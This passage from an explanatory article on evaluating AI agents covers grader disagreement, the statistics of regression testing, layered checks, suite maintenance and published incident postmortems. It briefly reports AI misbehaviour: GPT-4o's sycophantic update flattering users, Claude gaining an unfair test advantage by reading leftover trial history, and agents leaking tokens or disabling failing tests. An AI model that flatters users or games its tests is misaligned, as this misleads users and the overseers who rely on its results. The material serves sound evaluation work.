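Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before looking at outputs, and they doubt that more time would settle them. They compare graders to courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. Their study shows that criteria drift happens, but it covered only nine people working on one task for less than an hour, which is too little to show that drift never ends. Drift is probably also less of a problem when grading the amount of a refund than when grading whether a company is "well-known".

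Long training does not guarantee agreement either. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. Their agreement was −0.20 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. People agree well on other questions. Two annotators who checked WebArena's tasks for ambiguity and other faults typically reached 0.83 on a similar scale.

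When experts disagree, there may still be a right answer, since some of them may be mistaken. But a team that can't tell which expert is right can't build a grader that reliably matches the truth. Replacing the experts with several language models doesn't solve this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that models that grade one another can agree while drifting away from human judgement, for example by all preferring fluent answers to accurate ones.

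A shop can settle many disputes by choosing a policy. If the policy says that customers need no photograph for damaged goods under $20, a grader can apply that rule correctly even if the managers once disagreed about it. The verdict is then right only under that policy, and anyone who rejects the policy can reject the verdict. The shop will also meet cases that the people who wrote the policy didn't foresee, as the airline in τ²-bench did when an agent upgraded a ticket to change the flight. The argument is therefore strong where quality is a matter of judgement, and weak where almost everybody agrees, as they would about a refund sent to the wrong person.

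### Change after the test

An evaluation before release tests a particular agent on particular work, and both may change afterward. The provider may update the model, the shop using it may rewrite its policy, and customers may learn which requests succeed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes rankings as snapshots in time for similar reasons.

Even a very large and accurate test can become outdated when an agent starts receiving new kinds of requests. Suppose the shop's agent passed all 30,000 trials, which puts its failure rate at no more than 0.01% with 95% confidence. The shop then starts selling subscriptions. Refund requests for these make up 5% of the total, and the agent fails 40% of them. Its overall failure rate is now about 2%, or 200 times the bound, although the test result was correct for the requests it covered.

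The model that grades the work can change too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) studied the effect of replacing it with a newer model. The size and even the direction of the effect differed between written proposals and code reviews, so a correction made for one kind of work may be wrong for another. Switching to a judge from a different model family was at least as disruptive. The study covered only five version changes, too few to show how large such shifts usually are.

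Human graders' standards may also change over time. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) tested whether a system that generates research ideas still improved after its human raters' standards had changed. The researchers used a set of control ideas to estimate how the ratings had shifted between two waves. Without that estimate, higher scores from more generous raters could have been mistaken for better ideas.

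The argument from change applies only to unconditional verdicts, and it doesn't imply that every verdict goes out of date quickly. "Version 3 passed these tasks under the May policy" will remain true, but it becomes less useful once the shop runs version 5 under a different policy. To make an unconditional promise, the shop would have to predict what its customers, suppliers and competitors will do next.

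### Multiplying the layers of an evaluation

An evaluation has several parts, and some writers argue that their faults compound. In August 2026 Caban proposed a formula for this:

*V*<sub>total</sub> ≤ *V*<sub>1</sub> × *V*<sub>2</sub> × *V*<sub>3</sub>.

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. *V*<sub>1</sub> measures how well the test tasks represent the ability in question. *V*<sub>2</sub> measures how closely an agent's results with simulated users match its results with real ones. *V*<sub>3</sub> measures how closely the grader agrees with an independent standard. If the three stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the "valid signal", the product is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42.

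Caban estimated the first two factors for several benchmarks from published findings.

| Benchmark | *V*<sub>1</sub> | Finding behind *V*<sub>1</sub> | *V*<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 0.62 | An agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline tasks | 0.88 or 0.80, depending on users' dialect |
| OSWorld | 0.72 | Broken grading checks lowered scores by 28% in the Chrome section | 1.00 |
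| SWE-bench | 0.59 | Extra tests changed 41% of the leaderboard | 1.00 |
| WebArena | 0.97 | Grading faults shifted scores by 1.4% to 5.2% | 1.00 |

The last three have a *V*<sub>2</sub> of 1 because they do not use simulated people. Caban could not calculate *V*<sub>3</sub>, or the total, for any of the benchmarks. τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench grade with fixed rules, so there is no second grader to compare with. A fixed rule can also be consistent but wrong. For example, a rule that only checks for the word "Paris" will always accept the answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". WebArena uses a language model to grade some of its tasks, but nobody has published a comparison of that grader with people.

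Caban acknowledges that the formula is a conceptual model, not a proved theorem, and that it assumes faults at the three stages are independent. The estimates rest on rough proxies, and only the τ-bench estimate is based on a fault that the people who found it also classed as a problem with the tasks.

Caban's table also uses 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks, although that figure comes from the airline tasks. An agent that does nothing passes only 6% of the retail tasks, which would give a *V*<sub>1</sub> of 0.94 and raise *V*<sub>1</sub> × *V*<sub>2</sub> from 0.55 to 0.83. The factors also measure different things. A change in 41% of a leaderboard does not mean that 41% of the tasks are invalid, and multiplying such a number by a correlation does not produce a meaningful proportion.

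The product isn't reliably an upper limit either. Even if the factors did represent the share of tasks that each stage handles properly, the result would depend on how the faults overlap. In Caban's example, 70% of tasks would survive all three stages if the faults fell on the same tasks, rather than the 42% the formula gives. Only 25% would survive if the faults overlapped as little as possible. Caban maintains that biases shared between stages make the true figure lower than the formula's result, but shared faults can also make it higher.

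The formula shows that three mediocre stages can produce a poor evaluation even if none of them looks alarming alone. It also implies that a perfect total requires every factor to be 1. Nothing in the formula rules out a factor of 1, so it can't show that perfection is impossible. Caban does not claim that it can, and says that current evaluations still provide "directional signal".

### Machine-checked proofs and exhaustive tests

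Some grading comes very close to perfection. People and AI systems write mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean, and a program called the kernel checks each one. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, regardless of who wrote the proof or how well they explained it. A user who checks every proof doesn't need to predict how often an agent will succeed. Even an agent that fails nine times in ten can be useful, because the kernel rejects its failed proofs.

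However, the kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems. Their software produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases it proved a serious fault, such as a statement with a counterexample or with assumptions that contradict each other. The totals are not error rates, because many of the variants contain the same problems and some warnings are false alarms.

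The faults arose at every stage around the kernel:

- **The original problem.** One source problem had two variables the wrong way round, so it was false before anyone translated it into Lean.
- **The translation.** In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement can therefore look right to a mathematician and mean something else. A translator may also omit a condition, which can make a theorem false or much easier to prove.
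- **The surrounding software.** A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success for proofs that had not passed the normal kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected some of the problems and found that such defects can raise or lower a prover's score. The proof checker had correctly checked proofs against the formal statements, but those statements did not always match what the mathematicians meant.

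Exhaustive testing can also give a perfect verdict. If customers can request refunds only through a form with five reasons, four kinds of product, three periods since purchase and two methods of payment, there are 120 possible combinations. If the agent always responds to the same combination in the same way, the shop can try all 120 and compare the results with a table of correct decisions. The verdict then covers every case, but it is perfect only by the standard of that table.

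If the agent's responses vary at random, the shop can't be certain even in this case. It could run 300 trials of each combination, or 36,000 in total, and a perfect record would still be consistent with a 1% failure rate on any one combination. It could store the tested answers and reuse them, but then it would be running a lookup table instead of an agent.

These examples disprove the broad claim that nobody can evaluate anything perfectly. They work because each has a complete specification and a program can check either each output or every possible input. The shop has no complete specification of a good reply to a customer who writes three paragraphs about a broken teapot that was a wedding present, and no program that can check whether a reply is good.

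### The value of an imperfect evaluation

Some evaluations are much better than others, even when none can be perfect. In one study that Caban cites, grading by matching text agreed with human annotators barely more than chance would, scoring 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A single GPT-4o-mini judge scored 0.57, and the two annotators agreed with each other at 0.84.

Suppose half of the shop's new agent versions are good and half are bad. Releasing a good version earns $10,000, releasing a bad one loses $30,000, and keeping the old version changes nothing. Without a test, releasing a new version loses $10,000 on average, so the shop should keep the old one.

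An evaluation that passes 90% of good versions and 20% of bad ones changes this. If the shop releases only the versions that pass, its average result per candidate is

0.5 × 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.5 × 0.2 × $30,000 = $1,500.

If the shop followed an evaluation that passes 60% of good versions and 50% of bad ones, it would lose $4,500 on average. It would do better to ignore the evaluation and release nothing, so the evaluation is worth nothing. The first evaluation also makes mistakes, but it is worth up to $1,500 per candidate.

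### The claim that survives

The version of the claim that holds up is narrower than the slogan. *For an agent that does open-ended work in a changing setting, no team can at present guarantee, before release and at a bearable cost, a verdict that is right about every case and stays right.*

The argument that no evaluation system can be perfect rests mainly on finite testing and change over time, and neither point needs a deep theorem. Paying for more trials reduces the uncertainty from finite testing, but today's trials can't include a product that the shop invents next year. The argument is stronger where quality depends on judgement, because people dispute the standards, and where the team uses its score to train the agent or choose between versions, because Goodhart's law then applies. Rice's theorem adds almost nothing for a team assessing one agent.

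The claim also depends on facts that could change. Nobody can yet inspect a large neural network and prove how it will treat every customer, but the known hardness results do not rule out such proofs for particular models and narrow properties. A proof that the agent never reveals another customer's address would be very valuable because it would cover messages that nobody had thought to test. The shop would still have to decide what else counts as good service, and check that the proof's assumptions about its systems still held after each update.

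## What a maintainable evaluation system can achieve

A team that can't guarantee its agent's behaviour can still learn within hours that a new version has broken something that used to work. It needs tests it can run after every change, other ways to notice what the tests miss, and someone with time to maintain both. How well this works depends mostly on the smallest decline the tests can detect and on how many failures none of the methods catch.

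### Building the first suite

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. The online shop would find these in its support queue, its bug tracker and the checks staff already do by hand before a release. A small set is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. El Filali and Bedar also favour starting early, because a team can then still shape its criteria for success instead of fitting them to a finished product.

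Suppose a customer complains that the agent refunded the full price of a discounted mug. An engineer recreates the order in a test database, writes the customer's message and specifies the correct refund. The engineer then writes a reference solution and confirms that the grader passes it. A colleague who knows the refund policy independently grades a few sample results. If the colleague and the engineer disagree, they need to rewrite the task or clarify the policy before they test the agent.

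The suite also needs cases in which the agent should not act. If every task ends in a refund, the team may improve its score by building an agent that refunds everybody. Anthropic had this problem with web search in its Claude app, so its developers wrote some questions that called for a search, such as one about the weather, and others that didn't, such as who founded Apple. They still needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right. The shop could pair each refund task with a nearly identical one that the agent should refuse, such as the same mug returned a week too late. The grader has to check that the agent refused, or an agent that does nothing will pass.

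Each trial should start from a fresh copy of the database. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Shared resources can also make several trials fail for the same reason, such as a machine running out of memory, and those failures aren't evidence about the agent. The fresh copy can still contain the duplicate accounts and abandoned refunds found in a real database, as long as every trial starts with the same ones.

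For qualities that need a model judge, Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each quality, letting it answer "Unknown", and comparing its grades closely with human experts' grades. The shop should also check whether the judge's grades lead to the right decisions. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* tests this by comparing release decisions based only on a model judge with decisions based on reference labels.

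Somebody has to read transcripts to find the graders' mistakes, and Anthropic recommends reading a sample every week. It also found that evaluations were best maintained when a dedicated team owned the shared software, while product teams and subject experts wrote most of the tasks. A small company that can't afford a dedicated team can make one named person responsible. El Filali and Bedar add that engineers should not own the evaluation alone, because its thresholds determine how much risk the business accepts.

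### Capability and regression suites

A *capability suite* contains hard tasks that show what an agent is becoming able to do. A *regression suite* contains tasks the agent already passes, so a failure there suggests a change has broken something. If the shop averaged equal numbers of both kinds of task together, a ten-point gain on disputed damage could hide a ten-point loss on ordinary refunds. For this or a similar reason, Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, runs separate suites for measuring quality and detecting regressions.

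Once the agent reliably passes a capability task, the team can move the task to the regression suite. The team should run that suite after any change that could affect the agent, even if the model stays the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 releases of a coding agent's harness with the same model and found substantial differences in quality between versions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen suite after changes to the model, the prompts, the ranking of search results or the underlying documents.

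A regression suite should not block a release because of one failed trial. If an unchanged agent has a 99% chance of passing each of 50 tasks, it will fail at least one of them in about 39% of runs. The team can rerun the failed task three times. If the agent still had a 99% chance of passing, it would fail all three reruns one time in a million, so three more failures are strong evidence that something has broken.

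### The cost of upkeep

A small suite can be cheap to run. Trials on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost an average of $1.84 each, so the shop could run 50 tasks five times for $460. But Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that each regression check would cost $25,000 to $75,000. That estimate assumes 100 trials in each of 50 scenarios, at $5 to $15 a trial, to detect a ten-point fall in each scenario separately. Bhardwaj's own experiments used simpler tasks and cost only $227 for 7,605 trials, or about three cents each. A team should measure the cost of its own trials before deciding that it can't afford to repeat them.

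The software and staff time may cost more than the trials. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, an essay on evaluation infrastructure, describes a typical makeshift setup, with the tasks in one file, the judge's instructions in another, and a test environment that is only "basically the same" as the real one. To explain a changed score months later, the team needs a full record of each trial and a way to restore the database to its earlier state. Red Hat, a software company, considers it more important to keep sampling and annotating the agent's work than to choose a particular evaluation tool.

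Large suites also take a long time to run. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. A full run of the agent's 519-question benchmark took about three hours. The study used 574 usable runs, collected over 52 days, to test how well a smaller set of questions could estimate the full score.

Their method estimates each question's difficulty from earlier runs, sorts the questions by difficulty and divides them into groups of about equal size. It then picks the middle question from each group. With 200 questions chosen this way, the estimate differed from the full score by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 200 random questions. A more complex method that chose each question based on the previous answers reduced the error to 1.0. She and Lin still deployed the fixed set because it was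 simpler to run and let developers compare results on the same questions across versions.

The study also tested reusing old results for questions that the agent nearly always passed or nearly always failed. This method had an average error of 4.6 points when it ran a similar number of questions. A worse drawback for regression testing is that it assumes the agent will still pass the questions it used to pass. The study measured errors in scores and rankings but not how many regressions each method missed, so a shortened suite that estimates the average score well may still omit the one task that the agent now fails.

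### The smallest detectable decline

Suppose the old version of an agent succeeds at a rate of *p*<sub>1</sub> and the new one at a lower rate of *p*<sub>2</sub>. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and wants to report a difference in only 5% of comparisons where none exists. Each version then needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

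independent trials. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup>, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% rate of false alarms and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. A fall from 80% to 60% takes about 80 trials per version. A fall from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100, because the size of the fall is squared.

With 50 trials per version, the shop can reliably detect a fall from 80% only if the new version's success rate is about 55% or lower. With 20 trials, the rate would have to drop to about 40%. Anthropic's advice to begin with 20 to 50 tasks therefore suits an agent early in development, when changes have large effects, much better than a mature one. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 80% to 70% would take about 290 trials per version, so Bhardwaj's 100 trials per scenario are probably too few to detect one.

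A regression suite is more sensitive because its scores start higher and vary less by chance. Detecting a fall from 99% to 94% takes only about 210 trials per version.

Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number further, since only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply McNemar's test, a method from 1947, to those tasks. Suppose the old version passes 40 tasks that the new one fails, and the new version passes 20 that the old one fails. If neither version were better, each would be equally likely to pass any of these 60 tasks. The old version would then have less than a 1% chance of passing 40 or more, so the decline is probably real.

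The saving depends on how often the versions disagree. If they disagree on a share *d* of tasks and the success rate falls by *δ*, the number of tasks needed is about 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*<sup>2</sup>) / *δ*<sup>2</sup>. For a fall from 80% to 75%, this gives:

| Share of tasks on which the versions disagree | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 35%, as expected if their results are unrelated | 1,100 |
| 20% | 620 |
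| 15% | 460 |
| 10% | 310 |

Kübler and colleagues studied compressed versions of language models, which typically disagree with the originals on about 10% of questions. Agents may disagree more often because each trial involves many random choices. Pairing the tasks helps when some are consistently easy and others consistently hard. If an agent had the same chance of success on every task, pairing would not reduce the amount of testing needed.

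Kübler and colleagues also recommend dropping tasks whose results are unlikely to change, because those tasks add cost without helping to detect a decline. This makes sense for detecting a slight loss from compression, but in an agent's regression suite, the tasks that always pass are there to catch sudden failures. The shop should therefore keep some for every important function.

Bhardwaj proposes adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail for cases with too few trials to decide. The team can then run more trials or release the new version to a few customers. A sequential test can reduce the number of trials needed by checking the evidence as it arrives and stopping once it crosses a limit fixed in advance. Bhardwaj reports a 78% reduction from this method. Repeating an ordinary test until it gives the desired answer is not a substitute, because each extra check adds another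 chance of a false result.

A suite of 50 tasks can therefore reliably reveal a complete break in a function it tests, and probably a large fall in the average score. It can't reliably detect a decline of a few points, and it provides no direct evidence about kinds of request it leaves out.

### What each method misses

Teams also monitor real use, compare versions on live customers, collect complaints and read samples of the agent's work. Each method can reveal things that automated tests miss, but also has gaps.

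| Method | What it can notice | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Breaks in known functions, before customers meet them | Problems that nobody wrote a test for |
| Monitoring | Errors, delays and unusual behaviour across all real use | Wrong results that look normal |
| A/B tests | Changes in what customers do | Harm that customers don't notice, and small effects when there are few customers |
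| User feedback | Problems that nobody anticipated | Mistakes that customers overlook, tolerate or profit from |
| Human review | Subtle faults in tone, reasoning or procedure | Rare failures outside the sample |

A customer whose refund is $20 too high, for example, is unlikely to complain. Monitoring would record a successful refund, and an A/B test might even show higher satisfaction. An automated test that compares the refund with the correct amount would catch the mistake.

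A/B tests need as many observations as other comparisons. If the shop handles 200 refund requests a day and sends half to each version, detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 11 days. During that time, half the customers get the version that may be worse. Human reviewers are likely to miss rare faults. A reviewer who reads 100 random transcripts has about a 10% chance of seeing a fault that affects one request in 1,000.

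### The Swiss cheese argument

Anthropic compares these methods to slices of Swiss cheese, an image from safety engineering. Every slice has holes, but one slice may stop a failure that passes through another. The argument is weaker if the methods tend to miss the same failures.

Suppose an agent fails 1,000 times, and three layers of checking each miss 20% of those failures. If the layers miss failures independently, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of them, or 8 failures.

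Now suppose that no layer can detect 100 of the 1,000 failures. Each layer still misses 200 failures, so it misses 100 of the other 900, or about 11%. If those misses are independent, about one of the 900 gets past all three layers. In total, about 101 failures escape, or 10%, even though each layer's miss rate is still 20%.

A team would therefore gain more from adding a very different layer than from improving the existing ones. If every layer caught all the failures it could detect, the number that escaped would fall only from 101 to 100, and adding a fourth layer with the same blind spot could do no better. A very different layer that caught half of the failures the others can't detect, and nothing else, would cut the number to about 51.

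A team can test for shared gaps by breaking the agent on purpose, even though it can't count failures that nobody has found. Bhardwaj's system makes faulty changes to an agent's prompts, tools, model or available context and checks whether the tests detect them. The shop could remove a line from the refund policy in a test copy and see whether its automated tests, monitoring and human reviewers detect the change. The result would cover only the kinds of fault the team thought to introduce, but it would be better evidence than multiplying the layers' error rates.

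### Failures that passed several layers

Companies sometimes publish accounts of faults that escaped their checks. These accounts show why several checks can miss the same problem. They can't be used to estimate how often layered evaluation fails, because companies rarely publish accounts of the faults it catches.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update generally did well in automated tests and that users in a small A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

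OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the A/B test probably had the same blind spot as the training. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and the A/B test used the same ratings to judge the result, so a model that learned to please users would tend to do well on both. Human reviewers noticed a sign of trouble, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

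OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests and committing to block releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when measurements looked good. It also planned to give spot checks more weight and let some users try models before release.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the systems that ran Claude in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third sometimes made a model discard the most likely next piece of text. Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and releases to small groups, but none had revealed the faults.

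The misrouting fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Even if every affected request had failed, a success rate of 80% would have fallen only to 79.4%, and detecting that drop would have taken about 62,000 trials per version. A routine change later raised the share of affected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Some users were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which made the faults harder to see in the tests. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that might have explained the complaints.

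Anthropic developed tests that were better at telling working systems from broken ones, and decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that served customers. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. When a fault affects only certain servers, testing those servers matters more than running thousands more trials on others.

**Codex, October 2025.** Users complained that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had become worse, but the company's main product metrics and its employees' experience showed no clear decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports an investigation that found several small problems instead of one large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, repeatedly summarizing long conversations reduced accuracy, and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions made the agent switch languages mid-answer.

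OpenAI improved its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware involved. It also moved all employees to the same set-up as customers, removed more than 60 optional settings from its systems and created a permanent team to study real-world performance. OpenAI's investigators still missed a fault, which Fitch, an outside user, traces in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to a release on 1 October 2025 that changed the environment in which Codex ran other programs. The fault produced no obvious error messages and appeared only in release builds on certain computers. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than two months after OpenAI published its investigation.

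Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding agent, in March and April 2026, to three separate changes. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints for Fortune on 14 April, in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to make the agent faster. Its tests had detected a slight loss of intelligence and much shorter delays, but Anthropic misjudged how users would weigh the two. It reversed the change on 7 April.

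On 26 March, it introduced a change that was meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the agent no longer had a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by employees all missed the bug. A suite in which every trial starts fresh and finishes quickly would never create the idle session needed to trigger it. Two unrelated internal experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce.

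On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it. If the drop was three percentage points, from 80% to 77%, reliably detecting it would take about 2,900 trials per version, or about 860 paired tasks if the two versions had different outcomes on 10% of them.

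Anthropic decided to have more employees use the exact public version, as OpenAI had done six months earlier. It also committed to running a broad suite of evaluations for each model after every change to the agent's standing instructions, and to testing the effect of individual lines in those instructions. It would give changes that might reduce intelligence a longer trial and release them gradually.

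### Decisions the system can support

El Filali and Bedar argue that evaluation results should lead to decisions, such as whether to release an agent, withdraw it or give it more autonomy. The shop can set rules for some of these decisions in advance. It can block a version that repeatedly fails a refund task the previous version passed, and withdraw one that causes a sharp rise in wrong payments. It can choose between two versions when the difference in their test results is larger than chance would plausibly produce. When the result is inconclusive, it can release the new version to 5% of customers and watch for problems before releasing it more widely.

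Other decisions need more than a test result. An evaluation can measure how much accuracy the shop loses by making its agent faster, but managers still have to decide whether customers would accept the trade-off. A score on refunds below $100 is weak evidence of how the agent would handle refunds of $1,000, so the shop should test larger refunds before raising the limit. Even if the agent made no mistakes in 250 of those tests, its true failure rate could still be about 1.2%. If one mistake in 80 would be too expensive, the shop should keep human approval for large refunds or enforce a lower limit in the payment software.

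## How an evaluation should change as the agent changes

A rule such as "block any version that fails the refund tests" works only while those tests resemble the agent's work. A stronger model can make the tests too easy, a new refund tool can make their expected results wrong, and new customers can ask for things that no test covers. The team then has to change the tests, and every change makes it harder to compare this year's agent with last year's.

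### Four ways a suite goes out of date

When every version of a model passes nearly every test in a suite, the scores can't show which version is better. A suite can also miss an improvement while its scores still have room to rise. Qodo, a start-up whose software reviews code, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's guide explains that Qodo's tests gave the model one attempt at each coding problem, while the model's gains were on longer and more complex tasks. Qodo then built tests in which the model worked as an agent, and these showed its progress much more clearly. Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it sells the model, but the explanation is plausible.

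A mismatch between scores and users' experience is a sign that an evaluation needs to change. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, engineers at Cursor noticed that public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models, so they built their own suite, CursorBench. One of its tasks is an error report pasted in with the single word "fix".

A new agent harness or new tools can make a test suite outdated even if the model stays the same. Suppose the shop replaces its refund tool with one that can also issue store credit. Tests that look for the old tool will fail an agent that works correctly, and no test will cover store credit. A suite may be outdated if a cluster of failures starts on the day of the change, or if the agent never uses a new tool in any trial. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) points out that most benchmarks hold the harness fixed, so they can't measure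 what happens as an agent accumulates tools, skills and other agents. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) runs each task with the original tools, then again after three and five rounds of changes to them. The shop could do this on a small scale by running the same refund tasks with the old tool and the new one.

When users or their needs change, a growing share of requests will match no existing task. If requests about subscriptions grow to 5% of the total and staff sort 200 random transcripts a week, they will see about ten of these requests and almost certainly notice the change. They will probably miss a kind of request that makes up only 0.1% of the total, just as they would probably miss a rare fault.

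Some agents also change themselves by saving notes about past work or writing procedures for later use. Their results then depend on what they did before the test, even though nobody has released a new version. Ordinary benchmarks reset the agent's memory between tasks, so they don't measure the effect of these changes. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tests the same ability on unseen tasks before and after each update the agent makes. It uses different sequences of tasks to check whether lessons carry over to new cases, whether new lessons damage old ones, and whether the agent drops a rule that no longer holds. For example, an agent that learned in December to accept returns for 60 days should stop doing so when the shop goes back to 30 days in January.

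To test such an agent, the shop should still start each trial from a fresh copy of the database, but also load a saved copy of the agent's current memory. After each trial, the shop should discard whatever the agent learned during it, or the agent will gradually learn the tests.

### Moving, adding and retiring tasks

When a stronger model arrives, teams usually move the tasks that the agent now passes into the regression suite and replace them with harder ones. If they move tasks after too few passes, some will get there by luck. A task that the agent passes 80% of the time has an 11% chance of passing ten trials in a row, so a team that requires ten straight passes would move about four out of 40 such tasks into the regression suite, where they would cause false alarms. Requiring 20 straight passes cuts the chance to about 1%.

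Moving easy tasks out of a capability suite also lowers the suite's score. Suppose the suite has 50 tasks, and the agent always passes 20 of them and passes a third of its trials on the rest. Its score is 60%. After the team moves the 20 easy tasks out, the same agent scores 33%.

METR had to add harder tasks to the suite it uses to measure a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate with the old suite and 2.3 times with the new one. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and had to estimate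 how long the rest would take.

Developers are trying to automate this work. *EvoProbe* (2026) describes a system that finds where agents struggle and generates new tasks to test those weaknesses. Tasks aimed at a single model's weaknesses could make that model look worse than its rivals. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes how to reduce this risk by basing the new tasks on the records of several agents.

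Replacing tasks on a schedule limits the damage from leaks and from developers tuning the agent to the test. If the shop replaces a fifth of its capability tasks every quarter, the whole suite turns over in 15 months, but four fifths of the tasks stay the same from one quarter to the next. Another method, which takes less work and which Dong and colleagues recommend for computer-use tests, is to vary details such as page layout and network delay at random, and to record the starting number, or seed, so that anyone can reproduce the exact test. Varying the names and amounts in a task would make a memorised answer useless, but it would not add new kinds of request to the suite.

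The shop should also keep some tasks hidden from the engineers who tune the agent, and use those tasks only for release decisions. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that improve themselves, where the final evaluation must stay separate from creating updates and choosing between them. If a team uses the private tasks to choose among 20 versions, those tasks have become part of development, even if nobody has read them.

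The team should correct or remove a task when the conditions it assumes no longer hold. For example, if a shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14, a test that expects a refund on day 20 is now wrong. The team should also record why it made the change. Otherwise, it is hard to tell later whether somebody removed a task because the policy changed or because the agent kept failing it.

### Tests drawn from production

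Transcripts of real use are the best source of tasks for new kinds of work, but it is hard to reconstruct the situation in which the user made the request. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) started with 20,000 anonymised records of coding-agent sessions from June and July 2026, of which 14,603 involved code. Software selected 300 candidates that matched the overall mix of requests, and a second round of selection left 129 tasks. The mix was much broader than SWE-bench's, which concentrates on fixing bugs.

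For each task, agents reconstructed the user's files and software as they had been before the session. The researchers then replayed the recorded tool calls and compared the results with the originals. The average match was 0.92, where 1 means identical results, and human reviewers accepted 83% of the reconstructed sets of files. The average score on the 129 tasks doesn't estimate how often an agent satisfies its users, because the second round favoured tasks that separate strong agents from weak ones.

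*TraceDance* (2026) uses transcripts to test conduct, such as whether an agent leaks a password-like token into a log or disables a failing test. A simple program scans the transcripts for suspicious patterns, and a small, cheap model examines only the passages the program flags. The method assumes that a situation in which one agent misbehaved will make others more likely to misbehave too. It can cover private tools that the testers can't run, because it doesn't recreate the original environment.

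Production transcripts contain only what people asked of the current agent. Customers who have learned that it mishandles damage claims will phone instead, and a suite built from its transcripts will contain few damage claims. The shop should also draw tasks from the calls and emails that its staff handle. Cursor's offline tasks may also be unrepresentative. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that they come from the company's own engineers' sessions, and those engineers may not work as its customers do. Cursor also evaluates models in live use, which should reveal some of the differences.

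### Koc's proposal and adaptive testing

In the conference talk *Malleable Evals*, Koc (2026), an evaluation researcher at the software company Comet, proposes handing much of this maintenance to an agent. The application records its transcripts, and an evaluation agent checks them for changes in how the application is used. The agent notifies the people responsible for the application, and the test suite is then revised to cover the new behaviour. As a thought experiment, Koc supposes that 80% of an agent's work is stable and that the other 20% keeps changing and causes the serious trouble.

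Koc left the planned demonstration out of the talk because Comet's version was unfinished, so the talk offers no evidence that the whole loop works. Parts of the loop look practical, since Shi and colleagues have already turned transcripts into tests. An agent that reads every transcript could also find rare requests that a weekly sample of 200 would miss.

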